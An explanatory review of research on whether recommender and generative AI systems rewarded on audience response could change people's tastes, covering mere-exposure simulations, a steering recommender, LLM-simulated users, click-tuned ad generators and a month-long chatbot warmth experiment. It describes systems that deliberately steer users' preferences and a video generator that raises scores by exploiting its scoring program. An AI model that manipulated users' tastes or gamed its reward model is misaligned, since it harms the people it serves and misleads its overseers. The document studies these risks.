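Curmei and colleagues simulated one user at a time, with either 1,000 works that had two features each or 5,000 works that had eight. The recommender had to estimate the user's taste from her ratings. When the researchers gave the recommender perfect knowledge of her taste instead, the patterns were much the same, so they came from changes in taste rather than poor estimates.

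Under the mere exposure rule, a recommender that always chose the top-scoring work drew the user's taste to a single work. Each play moved the user's taste closer to that work and raised its score, so the recommender played it again. When the recommender chose at random, the user's taste drifted around the middle, where the user had no strong likes.

The softmax rule falls between these extremes, giving every work a chance of selection that rises with its predicted rating. Apart from an adjustment for scale, the chance is proportional to e^(β × rating). With a β of 1, a work predicted to rate 0.8 is about 1.35 times as likely to be selected as one predicted to rate 0.5. With a β of 5, it is about 4.5 times as likely.

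Curmei and colleagues measured engagement as the average rating. For the more selective softmax recommenders, engagement rose with the strength of the exposure effect. The catalogue was the same, so the extra engagement came entirely from the change in the user.

Reinforcement made a simulated user's taste swing up and down. A recommender that always picked the top-scoring work began with something she liked more than she expected, so her taste moved towards it and her ratings rose. Her expectations rose too, until nothing surprised her. Then a slightly low rating, caused by noise, counted as a disappointment and lowered her liking, which made the next rating disappointing too. Her liking fell almost to nothing, and once her expectations had dropped, the cycle began again with another kind of work. Curmei and colleagues found no such swings in the psychological literature, so they thought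 it especially important to test this rule on a real service.

When the baseline was combined with either of the other rules, taste still shifted, but over a smaller range, and it stayed biased towards the baseline.

### A recommender that steers

Curmei and colleagues proved that when people's tastes never change, no other way of choosing items gives a more varied selection than softmax for the same average rating. They then built a recommender that beats softmax on both variety and average rating when tastes do change.

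The steering recommender uses the softmax rule but considers only works that lie in the direction the listener's taste has just moved. Suppose songs are arranged around a clock face, with the listener's taste at 12. A selective softmax recommender plays her songs near 12, and a less selective one adds songs near 6, which she dislikes. The steering recommender plays songs between 12 and 3, and exposure moves her taste to 1. It then plays songs between 1 and 4, and continues this way around the clock face. She eventually hears songs from every hour, and each one is close to her taste at the time.

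Curmei and colleagues measured diversity over everything the user had consumed, so a month of folk followed by a month of techno counts as varied even if neither month was. They say that deliberately changing users' tastes is arguably undesirable, but neither of their two measures captures it. The steering recommender's advantage also depends on users' tastes following its recommendations. When they held tastes fixed, it did worse than softmax.

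### Weaknesses of the model

Human experiments suggest very different values for the step size, γ. Curmei and colleagues cite one in which each extra view of a product's proportions raised its attractiveness rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Rescaled to run from −1 to 1, that makes γ about 0.07 for someone who starts out neutral. Zajonc's three experiments with words, characters and photographs give about 0.015 by the same method. At 0.015, the listener in the example would need 27 exposures to stop disliking the song, instead of four, and a recommender trying to steer tastes could shift them much less with the same number of exposures.

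The mere exposure rule doesn't model tedium. The simulated listener's rating keeps rising, reaching 0.98 at the fortieth exposure, whereas people who listened closely in Szpunar and colleagues' experiment liked orchestral excerpts no better after 32 hearings than new ones. The hedonic adaptation rule doesn't model tedium either, although some of the evidence for it looks like evidence of tedium. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. They were probably tiring of that song, but the rule would move their whole taste towards its baseline just as fast if the song had changed.

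Old tastes also fade as new ones form. In the example, ten plays of one song cut the rating of an old favourite from 0.75 to 0.26, although the listener has not tired of it or heard anything to put her off. Real listeners, however, seem to keep returning to the music of their youth. Sguerra and colleagues raised both objections when they designed Ex2Vec.

The most serious weakness is that Curmei and colleagues never fitted the model to data. The last of their method's four steps is to test the predictions on a working recommendation system, which they mark as "not performed for this study". They also warn that the rules may not fit real behaviour well. The simulations are therefore good evidence that engagement and diversity scores can mislead if tastes shift as the model assumes, but they don't show whether tastes do shift that way.

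### Models with boredom, resistance and real users

Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, had already modelled tedium without the mere-exposure effect. In their model, enjoyment of a work falls with each consecutive exposure and recovers towards its original level while the work is not being played. If all works tire people and recover in the same predictable way, a recommender does best by always choosing the work that is most enjoyable at that moment. It would tend to rotate through the catalogue, because each play makes a work less attractive for a while. The model cannot represent an acquired taste, because no work ever becomes more enjoyable than it was at first.

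Darmasubramanian and colleagues combined the two effects in their 2025 model of advertising. They use the term "operant conditioning" for the lingering annoyance that repetition causes, whereas Curmei and colleagues used it for reinforcement. They also cite the 2022 paper for a decay rate of 0.98, but that rate controls how quickly old ratings drop out of a user's expectations, so it is weak evidence of how quickly annoyance fades.

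*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) instead lets the speed of change vary. Early recommendations move taste most and later ones move it less and less, because people's first experiences tend to shape their preferences most. If the step in the worked example started at 0.1 and shrank as 1/(*n* + 9) at the *n*th exposure, the rating after ten exposures would be 0.29 instead of 0.48. A service would then have more influence on newcomers to a style than on people with settled tastes.

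In two 2025 papers, users have some control over the process. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* simulates people who click less when they feel their opinions drifting. Those who kept clicking at a fixed rate drifted furthest, and the population's opinions came to resemble whatever the system recommended. Those who steadily cut back returned to their original opinions but eventually got no benefit from the service. People who adjusted their clicking to the amount of drift ended up in between, closer to where they began. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* cites surveys in which people choose strategically what to consume, although this is easier to believe of political opinions than of songs, since few people would listen to less of a genre to avoid coming to like it.

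Evidence from real users is scarcer. Ex2Vec and the boredom weights that Sguerra and colleagues published in 2025 come from data on Deezer users. *Modeling User Fatigue for Sequential Recommendation* (2024) reports an online test of a video recommender that predicts fatigue from how similar a video is to those a person has just seen. Viewing improved significantly among people who had already watched many similar videos. This supports the idea that people tire of a formula as well as of a single work, but this fatigue builds up over minutes, and the test does not show whether anyone's taste changed.

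*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) points out that a model of taste fitted to a service's records may learn the recommender's choices rather than the audience's taste, because the service chooses much of what people see.

Even in a randomised experiment, a lasting rise in engagement can be mistaken for a change in taste. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which engagement stayed higher long after a temporary campaign ended. The evidence suggested that the rise lasted because the recommender had learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and changed what it showed them.

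### When the system also makes the works

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the mere exposure rule to simulated users of an image generator. In each round, the generator produced 10,000 pictures, the users picked 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the generator further on the chosen pictures. The users' taste then moved slightly towards the generator's average output.

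When the generator trained only on its own pictures and users initially preferred aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent of the output to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, the output shifted towards cats instead. When 90 per cent of the training pictures were real photographs, spread evenly over ten subjects, the output stayed close to an even mix whichever subject users preferred. When half were real photographs, the four subjects the researchers most wanted to protect each fell to between 6 and 8 per cent of the output.

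Shifting taste probably contributed little to the collapse. The users already had the strongest possible preference for aeroplanes at the start, and their taste moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the output in each round. Users with fixed tastes would have kept choosing aeroplanes too. Wei and colleagues found the same collapse when they varied how fast taste moved. Their simulated users never tire of aeroplanes, but real users who tired of them might start choosing something else before the other subjects disappeared.

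### Language models as the audience

Some researchers now replace the simple rules with language models that simulate users. *SimUSER* (2025) had 50 such agents browse a film service that recommended only action and horror. The agents later rated films in those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations, and tended to rate very different genres lower. The paper presents this as a successful imitation of the exposure effect but calls for further validation. However, an agent whose record is full of action films may rate them higher because it infers that it is playing an action fan, not because of repetition.

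In these simulations, as in the field experiment, a lasting gain can come from the recommender. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) gave one product, a packet of make-up remover wipes, slightly more exposure for two rounds, and its lead in likes kept growing after the boost ended. The early likes may have kept the product high in the rankings without making any simulated shopper more fond of it. Similarly, the simulation in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) finds that repeated feedback narrows the range of categories users see, but this result does not concern what they like.

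When simulated users that run on language models get tired, it may be because researchers instructed them to. In *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026), watching and rating a film adds 40 points of fatigue for an agent that runs on GPT-4o and 10 for one that runs on the smaller GPT-4o-mini. These points represent tiredness with the session, so watching the same film again would tire an agent no more than watching a new one.

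*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) is the most direct test of whether language models respond to repetition as people do. It studies the illusory truth effect, in which people judge a claim more true when they have met it before. Each of four small models played a social media user and read five feeds of four posts each, commenting on posts, resharing them or ignoring them. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other posts appeared once. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. If repetition raised only the truth ratings, that would be an illusory truth effect. If it raised every rating, that would look more like mere exposure.

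The table gives the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones, from 336,000 ratings of 100 statements.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

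Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings more than its other ratings, which Bouleimen and colleagues count as an illusory truth effect. All of Qwen's ratings rose, with importance rising most, which they attribute to mere exposure. Llama rated repeated statements slightly truer but lower on every other measure. GPT-5-nano rated repeated statements less interesting, but its truth and importance ratings did not reliably change. An earlier study of an older OpenAI model had found a rise in truth ratings alone, so results can differ even between models from the same company.

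None of the four ratings measures liking, and the models rated statements rather than songs. Interest and sentiment are the closest to liking, and for each of them repetition raised the ratings from two models and lowered those from the other two. A record company that tested its release plans on Qwen would conclude that repetition makes people more interested, while one that used GPT-5-nano would conclude that it makes them less interested. Neither company could tell from the simulation which conclusion was right, and Bouleimen and colleagues did not have people rate the same feeds.

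When researchers ran identical feeds three times, the models gave practically identical ratings, even on a setting that should make their answers more varied. A thousand copies of one simulated listener may therefore provide little more information than one copy. The surrounding posts and the statement being rated each accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, so a song tested in one simulated playlist might get a different result in another.

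Each model also had an exact record of every repeat, because the five feeds stayed in the text it was working from, whereas people forget between exposures. A model that had praised or mocked a statement in its comments may have rated the statement to match. Bouleimen and colleagues chose small models for their speed and note that larger ones might respond differently.

A simulated audience would be more believable if it first reproduced results from experiments with people. Its liking should rise over the first few exposures, fall when it pays close attention to repeats that come close together, and fall less when the repeats are in the background. Bouleimen and colleagues compared five exposures with none, so their results can't show whether any of the four models would follow that pattern.

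## Which mechanisms a system rewarded on audience response could use

In simulations, changing an audience's taste increases the reward whenever the researchers' rules make it do so. To do the same with real audiences, a mechanism has to meet four conditions. First, the system must control the exposure, because it gains nothing from a song that listeners skip or that a platform won't play. Second, the change in liking must be large enough at the number of exposures the system can deliver. Third, the gain must appear in the rewarded measure within the period the operators count. Fourth, tedium must not cancel the gain.

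Whether repetition raises ratings enough to be worthwhile depends on what else the system could have played. Suppose ten plays raise a listener's rating of a song from 5.0 to 5.5. If the service also has a song that she hasn't heard and would rate at 5.8, playing that one would have been better, even though the mere exposure effect raised her rating of the first. A system that generates new songs cheaply has more of these alternatives, so repetition has to raise ratings more to be the better choice.

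### Repeating a work or its formula

Psychologists have tested repeating a single work more than any other mechanism a system could use. The gains were very small in both the largest experiments and Deezer's records. A radio station or autoplay service controls how often people hear a song, and any gain shows up within days. Tedium limits the gains, especially among people who listen closely.

Most of the gain in liking from repeated exposure stays with the repeated work. If a rival service carries the same song, the system shares that gain, because listeners can play the song there. A generated song that exists on only one service avoids this problem.

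A system can also offer different items built on the same formula, as a radio station does when it plays forty similar ballads once each. The evidence that liking spreads from familiar items to new ones with the same formula is moderate for letter strings, where the formula accounted for about half a point out of 7 in Gordon and Holyoak's experiment. The evidence is weak for music, especially music in an unfamiliar scale.

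Varying the surface details of a formula should delay tedium, as it does in advertising, though nobody seems to have measured by how much in music. But competitors can benefit from the formula too. If a listener comes to like ballads with a quiet verse and a late key change, she will also like a competitor's ballads of that kind more. The system keeps more of the gain if its formula includes something others can't easily copy, such as a recurring character or a particular voice.

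### Borrowed liking and pleasant surprises

Pairing a new work with something the audience already enjoys can also make them like it more, an effect called evaluative conditioning. The evidence for this effect is fairly strong, but the usual figure overstates what a system could gain. That figure, Hofmann and colleagues' average, compares pleasant pairings with unpleasant ones, and a system would use only pleasant ones. If both kinds contributed equally, pleasant pairings would increase liking by half the average, or about 0.26 standard deviations, compared with no pairing.

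The gain can appear immediately, but the system needs access to things that people like. Companies have tried to get that access by contract. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), OpenAI had announced a deal with Disney to license more than 200 characters for AI video, but the deal fell through when OpenAI decided to close the app. Suno, whose software generates songs from written descriptions, blocks requests for a song in the likeness of a known artist. But the singer Ali Gatie lets fans use Suno to remix his songs, as Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports. Fans of Gatie may like the remixes because they still contain his music, so this arrangement does not test conditioning. The owner of the liked thing can also charge for its use, which takes part of the gain.

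Timing pleasant surprises has the least evidence behind it. There is also a limit on how often a system can exceed expectations. Suppose a listener's expectation moves by a fixed fraction, α, of each surprise. Over any series of works,

total surprise = (final expectation − first expectation) / α

If she starts by expecting a 2 out of 10 and ends by expecting an 8, and α is 0.2, her surprises add up to 30 points, whether the service plays her 50 works or 5,000. Once her expectation settles at 8, her pleasant surprises and disappointments must cancel out. The service can choose when the good works arrive, but it can't keep beating her expectations on average.

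Timing could still benefit the system if a pleasant surprise brought people back more strongly than a disappointment drove them away. The gain would appear more in return visits than in ratings. Rivals would share it if listeners had learned to expect more of jazz in general, rather than of the service itself.

### Crowding out alternatives and teaching a demanding style

If liking depends on relative exposure, as Mrkva and Van Boven found, a platform could make people like one style more by showing less of everything else. The maker of a generated video usually can't do this. As an example of a platform's influence, Meta reports in *2026* (2026) that changes to how Facebook ranks posts raised views of unpaid posts by 7 per cent in the last quarter of 2025.

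Platforms differ in how much AI-generated work they show. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, studied 10,742 videos and classed 59 per cent of those that TikTok showed to new accounts as AI-generated junk, three times the rate on YouTube Shorts (Constantin, 2026, *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*). New accounts have no viewing history, so the figure may not apply to established users. In August 2026, Snapchat said that its Spotlight feed would downgrade clips made wholly by AI (Hutchinson, 2026, *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI slop*).

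Crowding out other styles is partly self-defeating. On the salience account, a style gains nothing from filling the whole feed, because it no longer stands out. Its repeats also come closer together, so tedium sets in sooner. But the rewarded measure may still rise, because a viewer who finds little else to watch spends her time on what remains, even if she likes it no better than before. The platform gains at the expense of other styles, and rivals who make the same style also gain.

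Evidence that people can be taught to enjoy a demanding style is mixed. Asking people questions about difficult portraits and introducing a genre in stages both seemed to help, but ratings of very unusual music stayed low. Tedium should be the smallest problem here, because the listener still has more to learn. It is harder to ensure that people come to like the style while the system is still measuring their responses.

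Suppose a service can play either an easy song or a demanding piece once a day. The easy song earns a rating of 5 every time. The demanding piece earns 3 on the first day and 0.2 more each day until it levels off at 7. Its rating matches the easy song's on day 11, but its total is then 11 points lower and doesn't catch up until day 21. After 30 days, its total is 18 points higher. A service that compared totals after two weeks would drop the demanding piece, while one that compared them after a month would keep it.

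Listeners can also leave before the gain arrives. If a tenth of the remaining listeners give up after each hearing they rate below 5, only 35 per cent are left on day 11. A listener who stays and learns to follow one company's free jazz can follow anyone's, so the company that taught her may lose her to a competitor with a better catalogue. Of the six mechanisms, this one benefits competitors the most.

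### Is a fixed formula the most usable route?

The table applies the four conditions to a system that both makes and selects works and counts audience response over a few weeks.

| Mechanism | Control of exposure | Size of the effect | Gain within weeks | Tedium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one work | Good on radio or automatic playlists | Small | Yes | Possible after about ten plays |
| Varying a formula's surface | Good on radio or automatic playlists | Small, and doubtful for unfamiliar sounds | Yes | Probably slower |
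| Pairing with liked things | Depends on access to them | Small to moderate | Yes | Little evidence |
| Timing surprises | Good, if there are better works to hold back | Unknown | Perhaps, in return visits | Surprises shrink as expectations rise |
| Crowding out alternatives | Needs most of a person's feed | Small in the laboratory | Yes, even without more liking | Sooner |
| Teaching a demanding style | Needs a willing listener | Large for some people | Often not | Latest |

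Of these mechanisms, varying the surface of a fixed formula looks the most usable. It needs no licence, it works for a system that controls only part of what someone hears, and listeners should tire of it more slowly than of a single song. Demanding styles look the least rewarded, because audiences respond poorly at first and come to like them only later. Both conclusions are inferences from experiments that mostly tested something else, and the first conclusion has serious problems.

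A formulaic pop song can get a good response on its first play without changing anyone's taste, because most listeners already know the usual form. Formulas may also be easier to generate. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, Suno's chief executive says the company's models are very good at country and pop, and suggests this may be because some genres are "somewhat more formulaic" than others. So a system that produces a lot of formulaic pop may be using a taste people already had, or producing what it generates best. Neither would show that exposure had made people like the formula more.

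The test of a video recommender suggested that people also tire of styles. Listeners look for variety, and slightly unusual songs do well on the charts. In September 2026, Suno released a version of its software designed to give less predictable results. The company aimed it at musicians who want to experiment, so the release is better evidence about people who make songs than about listeners.

*Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), a survey of methods, concludes that tuning a music generator on preferences improves quality and relevance while preserving diversity. But a generator can produce diverse songs overall and still keep sending each listener the same kind.

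A formula may also reveal that a work was made by AI. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people gave lower ratings to images and poems they believed were AI-generated. In one, 201 people rated 40 images and said how likely each was to come from AI or from a person. If a familiar formula became a sign of AI, its ratings could fall as people learned to spot it. But people may instead think a work is AI-generated because they dislike it. In another experiment, all the music was by human composers, yet how much listeners liked an excerpt still predicted whether they thought a human or an AI had composed it. If so, people might be less likely to attribute a formula they enjoyed to AI.

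Given these objections, a system tuned on audience response would probably move through a series of formulas rather than keep one indefinitely. When enough people tired of a formula and the response fell, the system would switch to another, which costs little if generation is cheap. How profitable this would be depends on how quickly people tire of a formula whose surface details keep changing.

### Four weeks with the same AI

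The best experiment on repeated exposure to AI output concerns conversation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of a chatbot that differed in warmth. The warmest joked, expressed feelings and built a relationship with the user, while the coldest was formal and avoided building one. The researchers varied the warmth by degrees by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity. The design still resembles a fixed formula with a varied surface, because each version kept the same manner while the conversations changed daily.

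Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version of a chatbot, and each person talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal matters and others discussed government policy. After each conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

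In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. People therefore tired slightly of the warm manner, not of talking to an AI in general, and came to like the cold manner more.

This is evidence that people tire of a formula, but they tired slowly. The warm versions lost only about three points in a month and still led at the end. If both trends continued linearly, the cold versions would draw level about 31 sessions after the first, or a little over six weeks of weekdays. Their total ratings would take about twice that long to catch up. A system rewarded on first impressions would choose a warm manner, and so would one rewarded on the sum of four weeks of ratings. The plain manner is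 something of an acquired taste, and the experiment suggests that such tastes go unrewarded over short periods.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether wanting, meaning the desire to continue, diverged from liking. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose over the month in every condition, but faster with the warmer versions. People who had used these versions also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. After a single conversation there was no reliable difference of this kind.

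On average, the warm versions' lead in liking shrank while their lead in wanting grew. The evidence that liking and wanting diverged within individuals is weaker. Kirk and colleagues classified each person by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting did not rise | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The worrying group is the 23 per cent of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Wanting rose in 68 per cent of people and liking fell in 41 per cent, so if the two changes had been unrelated, about 28 per cent would have shown both. The actual share was lower, so liking and wanting still tended to move together. Warm versions made the combination somewhat more common, by about one extra person in every 23, though the test looked only for an increase.

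Another reason for caution is that much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot. The researchers also set the timetable, so people could not show how much they wanted to use it by coming back more often. At the end, people could choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44 per cent did. The warm and cold versions did not differ reliably in this. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one conversation, but people were not randomly assigned between the two studies these figures come from.

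The difference between liking and wanting affects what a reward encourages. A system rewarded on ratings would have some reason to change a manner that people were tiring of. One rewarded on return visits could keep that manner as long as people came back, and people may come back for reasons unrelated to how good the experience is. In a 12-month survey of more than 2,000 adults, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* found that people who felt less socially connected later used social chatbots more.

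No comparable experiment seems to exist for generated songs, pictures or films. Most experiments on such works measure liking after one exposure. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) found a correlation of .37 between people's attitudes to AI and their liking for generated music, but it could not show whether hearing more of the music would improve either.

Commercial results for AI video feeds don't show whether repeated exposure changes what users like. OpenAI's Sora app, a social feed of AI video, topped Apple's download chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. By January 2026 its downloads had fallen by 45 per cent, and in March OpenAI announced its closure. Downloads count new users, so the fall doesn't show that existing users got bored. Meanwhile, Meta was testing a separate app for Vibes, its own feed of AI videos, and said that interest was growing, but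 it gave no usage numbers (Kumari, 2026, *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*).

### Generated work already tuned on response

Companies have published more about tuning generated work on audience response in advertising, where clicks are easy to count, than in any other field. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe a Meta tool that suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. They collected past advertisements that differed only in their wording and trained a scoring program to predict which version drew more clicks. They then trained the text generator to write texts that scored highly, and penalized length because the generator tended to write too much.

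In a ten-week test in 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers, those with the tuned tool had a click-through rate 6.7 per cent higher than those whose tool only imitated good advertisements. An increase of that size would raise 100 clicks per 10,000 views to about 107. Advertisers with the tuned tool also created 18.5 per cent more variations. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so part of the gain may have come from the larger number of variations.

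*AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with video advertisements on TikTok. The system picks from more than a dozen editing and generating strategies, then drafts a video for the product. One strategy finds successful advertisements and writes a script that imitates their narrative patterns for the new product, so the formula stays the same while the surface varies. To learn what works, the system made 12 videos for each product and showed them to users at random. It counted a video only after at least 1,000 views and compared the best performer with the worst. Part of the training reward went to strategies that had done well across many products.

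The tuned version raised clicks by 2.72 per cent over the untuned version, and the rate at which clicks led to purchases or other results by 2.63 per cent. Bu and colleagues also trained a second scoring program on human judgments of quality, to catch clickbait and visual faults. It agreed with human raters 69.5 per cent of the time, but it picked the video with more clicks only 53.3 per cent of the time, when guessing would score 50. Quality by the raters' standards was therefore a poor predictor of clicks. Adding quality to the reward barely changed the results for clicks. Judged by the scoring program for clicks, the tuned system beat the untuned one in 61.0 per cent of comparisons when it was trained on clicks alone, and in 60.5 per cent when it was trained on both.

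*Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that generates advertisements to suit individual users' predicted interests. The system describes a video's content separately from its style, rhythm and atmosphere, so it can make many stylistic versions of the same content. It is rewarded mainly for user responses, such as clicks and purchases, and penalised if quality or relevance falls below a set level. Advertising revenue was 1.87 per cent higher than with a system that only picked existing videos. About half of that gain came from better descriptions of the videos, which raised revenue by 0.90 per cent without any generation.

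None of these gains shows that anyone's taste changed. The training used by Meta and TikTok compares versions of an advertisement under similar conditions, so it would miss some changes in taste. If a year of generated videos had made people fonder of AI video in general, both videos in a pair would gain clicks and the comparison would come out the same. If people had grown fonder of one narrative pattern, videos that used it would win more often, and the system would make more of them. The system's earlier videos might have helped to cause that change in taste, but the reward would go to the winning video and not to them.

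In music, companies have published less. Shulman says that Suno collects data on which songs its users prefer and trains its models on it with reinforcement learning. He agreed with his interviewer that a music company can use such data more freely than makers of text chatbots, who worry about flattery. But Suno has limited control over exposure, because about 90 per cent of its daily users make something themselves and so decide much of what they hear. Shulman also says that people don't reliably use a model more when it wins 10 or 15 per cent more comparisons.

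Other measures of response are also poor guides to preference. *APEX* (2026) tested a program that predicts how popular an AI-generated song will be. Its predicted number of likes barely helped to identify which of two songs people preferred (0.518, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A generator can also raise its score without pleasing anyone more. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), which used hired raters' judgments instead of audience response, found that one training method achieved high scores for visual and motion quality partly by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring program.

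Singh, Aryasomayajula and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI-generated music with user-guided training*, tuned a music generator on its users' ratings and judged the method by how much the average rating rose in each round. If the same people rate every round, some of the rise could come from familiarity with the generator's sound rather than from better music.

Even if a mechanism would increase a system's reward, that isn't evidence that any system pursues it. Here, a system pursues a change in taste if it accepts a weaker response now because the exposure will raise the response later. A company could test for this by training two copies of one system, rewarding the first for the response to each work as it is shown and the second for the response over the following three months. Both would then choose works for randomly assigned newcomers. If the second copy began with works that newcomers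 rated lower, and those newcomers later rated works in the same style that they hadn't heard before higher than the other group did, the company would have good evidence that the longer-term reward had taught the system to shape taste.
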